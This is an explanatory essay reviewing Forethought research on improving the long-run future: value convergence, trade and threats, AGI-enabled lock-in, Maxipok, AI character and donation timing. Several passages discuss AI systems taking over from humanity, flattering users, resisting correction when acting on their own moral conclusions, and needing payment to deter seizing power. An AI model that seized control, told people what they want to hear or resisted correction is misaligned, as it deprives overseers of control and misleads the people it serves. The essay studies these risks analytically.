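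### Would most people aim for the best future?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a narrow target does not by itself make F low, because future people might find the right values and act on them. They compare this to aircraft, which are common even though very few arrangements of metal can fly, because people set out to build them. For most people to aim at the right target, agreement would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating. People would also have to want to promote what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would still want to protect nature after learning that something else was better does not have this motivation.

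Many readers of early drafts expected such agreement. A surprising number thought that even a dictator, given good conditions, would work out what is valuable and pursue it. One reason for optimism is that superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical errors and do millions of years of moral thinking on each person's behalf. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such reflection will become available, but doubt that it will lead everyone to the same conclusions. People would begin with different values and choose different ways of reflecting. Politicians already pick advisers who share their outlook, and most people may see no reason to obey a future self whose conclusions seem alien to them.

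They also think that agreement today is weak evidence that people will agree in the future. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate goals can all want them. But what people want could diverge as they pursue those goals further, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide, because many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organising. Chickens cannot do this, and people could design digital servants never to complain.

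Their main argument applies whether or not moral facts exist independently of what people think. If they do, the moral truth may be so strange that people who learn it are unmoved, or avoid learning it. If they don't, nothing leads different people to the same conclusions. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them with the fewest resources. The second half of this argument assumes that few possible futures are near-best. If many were, rough agreement would be enough, so a reader who rejects *No Easy Eutopia* has much less reason to accept this argument.

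Brobin objects that the essay assumes people would discover moral truth through reflection. If they instead perceive it through a moral sense that AI lacks, AI advice could mislead them. When a reader raised this possibility in the discussion thread, Moorhouse saw no strong reason why AI could not reason about morality as humans do. He was more worried that AI would learn to tell people what they want to hear, because developers have no agreed set of right answers to train it on.

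Abundance is the other main reason for optimism. Once people are millions of times richer, they will run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that most resources will go to whichever wishes are hardest to satisfy, but these may be selfish, such as wanting more copies of oneself or wanting to own galaxies as collector's items. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what they would earn from a 5 percent return on their $16 trillion. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is only weak evidence, since today's billionaires are still nowhere near as rich as the people the argument describes.

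### Trade and threats

If only some people have the right values, they might still get most of what they want through trade. Suppose the majority wants a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get a nearly ideal future by their own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of possible futures would be that good. Superintelligence could help by making contracts enforceable and bargains easy to find.

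Brobin thinks this requires something unlikely: only some people are right about morality, but those people have significant power. But in the essay, the group could be as small as one person in a million, which could be enough if its members' goals take few resources. If the correct moral theory sets no upper limit on value, though, they would want nearly all the galaxies, and so might other groups with unlimited wishes. Neither side could then gain much from a bargain unless some use of resources served both, so the group would find it hard to succeed without the power Brobin describes.

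In a later Forethought essay, *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor argue that people could get around this problem by pooling resources for things they all value slightly. They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy and value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some shared good, such as new flourishing civilisations. Acting separately, they would all choose the simulations. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain. But everyone would prefer the others to contribute. In one calculation, 100 million people can sign a contract that takes effect if 90 percent join, and success would bring each of them $900 in benefits for a $1 payment, yet the contract has only a 0.001 percent chance of succeeding.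 They therefore favour widely shared power together with governments that can tax. The argument does not hold for everyone's preferences, since people who always give a fixed share of their money to good causes, as many seem to do now, would not give more even if each dollar achieved more. The shared good also has to be worth having, and people could agree to fund something worthless or cruel.

Threats could undo much of what trade achieves. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over resources. On theories that weigh bad things heavily, or score them separately from good things, a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. If society could prevent such threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trade to produce a mostly-great future on most of the theories they consider, except those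 on which value grows in proportion to resources. They have not studied threats in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1 percent. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent because of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly after further analysis, to between 5 and 10 percent. This range is his judgement of how these considerations balance, not a calculation. If S is 0.8, the problem of flourishing is 36 to 76 times as large as the problem of survival.

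One reader in the discussion thread accepted that the target is narrow but questioned the point of aiming at it. The reader argued that since the two authors expect humanity to miss, it might be better to improve society step by step and settle for a very good future that is easier to reach. This approach is compatible with the authors' measure of value, in which going from 10 to 20 percent of the best feasible future counts for exactly as much as going from 90 to 100 percent. Work on flourishing can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody reaches eutopia.

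## What can be done now to improve the long-run future?

Flourishing may be a much larger problem than survival, but working on it makes little sense if nothing people do today can make a lasting difference. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view. In one common version, the effects of present actions "wash out" over millions of years, except for those of preventing extinction. He answers the objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

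### Is extinction the only thing that lasts?

MacAskill first questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction might be worth about 75 percent less than it appears.

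The objection applies even less well to AI takeover. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so its takeover would be a long-term disaster only if that civilisation were worse than a human one. MacAskill argues that people willing to make this judgement have no strong reason to refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

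In a forum comment, MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50 percent chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. The first figure is low partly because it excludes AI takeover, after which AI would still spread to the stars. The second includes events whose effects nobody could foresee. He would give a lower figure for predictable effects, but not low enough to change the comparison.

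### How AGI could make power permanent

Almost nothing in history has stayed fixed for long, but MacAskill doubts this will continue. History could be unpredictable for a time and then settle, like a roulette ball. Past rulers lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, or faced rebellions, rivals and unexpected inventions. Advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles to keeping control.

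Suppose a dominant power wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the document and to have the goal of enforcing it. It puts this AGI in charge of robot police and soldiers, which also watch for anyone building disloyal machines. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could make a treaty binding in the same way if they could inspect each other's AI systems.

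Rulers could also live indefinitely. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design them to support it. Even without a dictator, a society's moral views could stop changing if people chose the views of their children and their AI systems, because it would lose the fresh thinking that new generations bring.

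Some changes would make disruption rarer even if nobody planned them. New inventions will stop destabilizing governments once there is little left to invent, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so the race to settle them could begin soon after an intelligence explosion.

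Nobody would need all this technology at the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where lock-in means that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build a permanent regime. He thinks it's possible that the American founders have already passed that point, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal values into the institutions that follow.

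He expects such events soon because he expects AGI soon. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045. During an intelligence explosion, a small lead could grow into a decisive one, and the danger from new weapons would give leaders a reason to expand surveillance. Longer lives would give them a selfish reason to hold on to power. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that drop to events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

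This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can last, but some doubt remains about what would last. An AGI enforcing a constitution would have to apply its wording to situations nobody foresaw, and the AGI's concepts might shift as it learned. Reloading the original AGI would reveal drift, but it might have no clear answer to the new question. And if thousands of independent societies settled space, their differences might average out, so improving one would barely change the total value.

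The harder problem is knowing which effects would be good, and many of MacAskill's practical proposals require such judgements. For example, he expects the survivors of a global catastrophe to build a less democratic world than today's, because he thinks the present level of democracy is partly luck. But when he discussed this on the forum, he said that others had challenged him on it and that his case did not feel very strong.

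### Is existential risk all that matters?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok for people who want to do good impartially. Under this rule, they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

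In the main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent, through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. Maxipok favours creating the world government, even though this would make the expected future worse.

To separate the two effects, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the total gain is

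(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from reducing existential risk, and the second is the gain from a better trajectory. If K₀ is 1, the world government gains 0.01 on the first term and loses 0.05 on the second, for a net loss of 0.04.

Maxipok would be reliable if the second term were always small, as it would be if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy. Bostrom suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all drift towards the best path, which would be one reason to believe it. *Better Futures* had already cast doubt on such convergence.

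Another possible reason is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than typical ones, so only futures devoted to it would have much value by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. But few people would think it obviously wise to trade ten years as good as their best moments for a one in a thousand chance of ten years of the best experience possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

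Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. Those who want the best use might hold 10 percent of the galaxies or 60 percent, and raising their share would improve the future even if it prevented no catastrophe. People who think that only extinction has lasting effects cannot rely on Maxipok either. They should maximise the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives, and work on AI alignment would lose its priority because an AI civilisation would count as a surviving one.

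Some readers objected that Maxipok is a heuristic, so a counterexample does not refute it unless there is a better heuristic to replace it. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which institutions should last. These are good reasons to keep Maxipok for some purposes, particularly diplomacy, but they do not show that work on other kinds of lock-in is worthless.

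### Keeping options open

MacAskill lists possible ways to improve the long-run future in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He warns that he has not vetted them deeply and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful. Some aim to delay decisions that would be hard to reverse.

One such decision is who controls advanced AI. Governments could make coups harder by buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring AI systems to obey the law, and limiting what even senior executives can do with them. Democracies could also try to stay ahead of autocracies by using export controls and protecting AI models better against theft.

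Governments could agree to restrict large ownership claims in space before anyone can make them. The restrictions might apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 percent the size of Earth's. A new treaty could include a clause that allows ownership of anything beyond the solar system only with international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because the governments concerned consider rapid expansion into space very unlikely.

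He also wants important laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. A drawback of expiry dates is that everyone may spend heavily on gaining influence before the renewal.

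Slowing the intelligence explosion would delay many decisions at once. A country or coalition could build a large enough lead to be able to pause. Or the United States and China could limit the number of chips or power stations they build each year, each keeping to the limit as long as the other does. MacAskill thinks both governments would dislike an economy that doubles every six months, because such rapid change would threaten whoever is in power.

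The proposals can work against each other. A large lead makes it easier to slow down, but it also concentrates power, which is one of the outcomes MacAskill most wants to avoid. He therefore prefers a lead held by a coalition of democracies, or by a country that divides control among several companies. It is uncertain whether such an arrangement would survive the pressure of a race.

### Steering the trajectory

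Other proposals are meant to improve the decisions that people fail to delay. If a single project builds superintelligence, that project could become something like a world government, so its internal rules would matter enormously. Countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. They could expand that role and use it to insist on a share of control.

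MacAskill also wants early debate about economic and political rights for digital minds, not only about their welfare. He expects almost all future beings to be digital, and companies that profit from owning them will have little reason to raise the subject. He fears that whoever seizes resources in space will get to keep them ("seizers keepers"), but says he doesn't know what a fair division would be. He recommends better voting methods and AI tools that help people reason, and he suggests that donors could pay for AI systems to research these questions as soon as the systems can do it well.

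One of MacAskill's arguments conflicts with the rest of the list. If the value of the future is the product of several factors, the future is better when they all go well together. A single good decision-maker might then be better than many who each get something wrong. He finds this argument intriguing but says people should be very careful with it, because centralised power has a terrible record.

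### Case study: the character of AI systems

MacAskill and Davidson developed one of the proposals, work on AI character, much further in *The importance of AI character* (2026). They use "AI character" to mean traits such as how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic AI systems are, and in what circumstances. In the version they posted on the EA Forum, *AI character is a big deal* (2026), they call work on it "among the most valuable things that people can do today".

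If a president who had lost an election ordered an automated army to keep him in office, fully obedient soldiers would do it, while soldiers trained to respect the constitution would refuse, as human soldiers sometimes have. Less dramatic cases would be far more common. An AI adviser that serves only its user's narrow interests might help a minister win an argument for a policy, while one with better character might point out that the policy would hurt people. Across millions of conversations, such differences could affect many decisions during an intelligence explosion.

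An AI's character could also matter if it took over. An AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and use only the resources beyond the solar system. It might also fill those distant places with flourishing minds instead of something worthless or cruel. MacAskill concedes that this benefit is limited, since developers who fail badly enough to lose control have probably failed to instil good values as well.

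MacAskill would like AI to be morally uncertain and to want what is good, whatever that turns out to be. If its way of reasoning about ethics is slightly mistaken, the error may correct itself over time, whereas an AI with slightly mistaken fixed values will tend to protect them. But an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may be less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct it or shut it down. MacAskill sees this as a real and possibly major trade-off. He also doubts that companies will build such systems, because companies want predictable answers and no controversy.

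A broader objection to the proposal is that customers, governments and competition may largely determine how AI behaves, leaving researchers little room to change it. MacAskill and Davidson reply that these constraints are loose, that some changes have large benefits and small drawbacks, and that early choices may persist. They also argue that good character could smooth the transition even if competition eventually determines how AI behaves. This reply works well for a refusal to help with coups, since few paying customers would want that help, but it is less convincing for an AI that often questions what its users want.

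MacAskill also wants safeguards in case AI lacks good values. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he proposed making superintelligent AI very risk averse, paying it for its work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with it. A risk-averse AI with goals of its own might prefer a guaranteed payment to a risky attempt to seize everything. This works only if training really makes the AI risk averse and the AI trusts people to pay.

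### Viatopia

These proposals need some common aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill suggests one that does not require knowing what the best future is. Viatopia is a halfway stage from which society could reach a near-best future. He compares aiming for it to lost hikers climbing to higher ground before they choose a route.

MacAskill thinks any utopia that people designed as a destination today would probably appall their descendants, as many past utopias appall readers now. But he also thinks fixing the most urgent problems one by one isn't enough. During an intelligence explosion, people would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and they would need some idea of what future they were aiming for. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the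 ability to coordinate, a wide range of options still open, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill applies the idea of lock-in escape velocity to the long reflection on humanity's values. The reflection would not have to be secure for centuries from the start, because a short period of reflection could be used to secure a longer one.

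Critics found the idea vague. One asked for an example where pursuing it would differ from solving problems one at a time, since people who do that also want wealth, knowledge and safety. The same reader suggested that competitive markets with suitable taxes might already qualify. Another replied that markets can be efficient while billions of people remain poor, unless governments also redistribute a great deal. Because the concept might include such different societies, it gives limited guidance, and MacAskill does not say in his list how much abundance to give up for more time to think. The concept is more useful for ruling out options such as a permanent constitution written in a hurry.

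### Give now or wait?

People who accept all this still have to decide when to spend their money. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson discussed the case for saving most of it. A donor who takes transformative AI seriously might expect investments to grow 10-fold to 100-fold. During the intelligence explosion, AI workers could do work that charities now struggle to hire people for, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains.

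The most detailed reply came from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. Carol N posted the reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, on the EA Forum on 7 August 2026. According to the post, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought it should be 30 to 50 percent. A donor with a $10 billion budget would then give $3 billion to $5 billion instead of $500 million.

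Manifund's main argument is that future donors already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If they wait until their money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will have grown tenfold too, and their $10 billion will be only about 1 percent of the total.

Everyone in this example earns the same investment return, so the donor's share falls only because so much new money arrives. If impact depends on share, as Manifund assumes, waiting is better only if each percentage point of funding does more than about 50 times as much good during the intelligence explosion as it does now. MacAskill's argument about AI workers is a reason to think the multiplier could be large. Neither side has shown whether it is above or below 50, and that threshold depends on Manifund's guess about future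 giving.

MacAskill and Manifund also disagree about work with long lead times. MacAskill would still fund good current opportunities, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total, but he thinks the best spending today is often whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, later. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do this, because new organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and donors need practice before they can give away huge sums well. It also points to elections, since the leaders chosen in 2028 may be in office during the intelligence explosion. Manifund itself would benefit from some of its other suggestions, including $100 million for its own grant programme.

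Another objection is about control. MacAskill has suggested that a foundation could hand its work over to an aligned AI, which sounds to Manifund like letting AI take over. The plan does depend on people solving enough of the alignment problem before most of the money is spent.

MacAskill sees weaknesses in his own case for waiting to donate. He worries that philanthropy may depend on lessons that people can learn only one after another in the real world, however much AI thinking they can buy. If so, Manifund is right about starting early. He also thinks the case is much weaker for small donors, and he takes seriously the risk that a donor's values will change while the money grows. Donors could guard against that by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution.

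MacAskill discussed spending on AI labour again in his October 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, but the episode's summary includes no new figure for how much to give before 2030.
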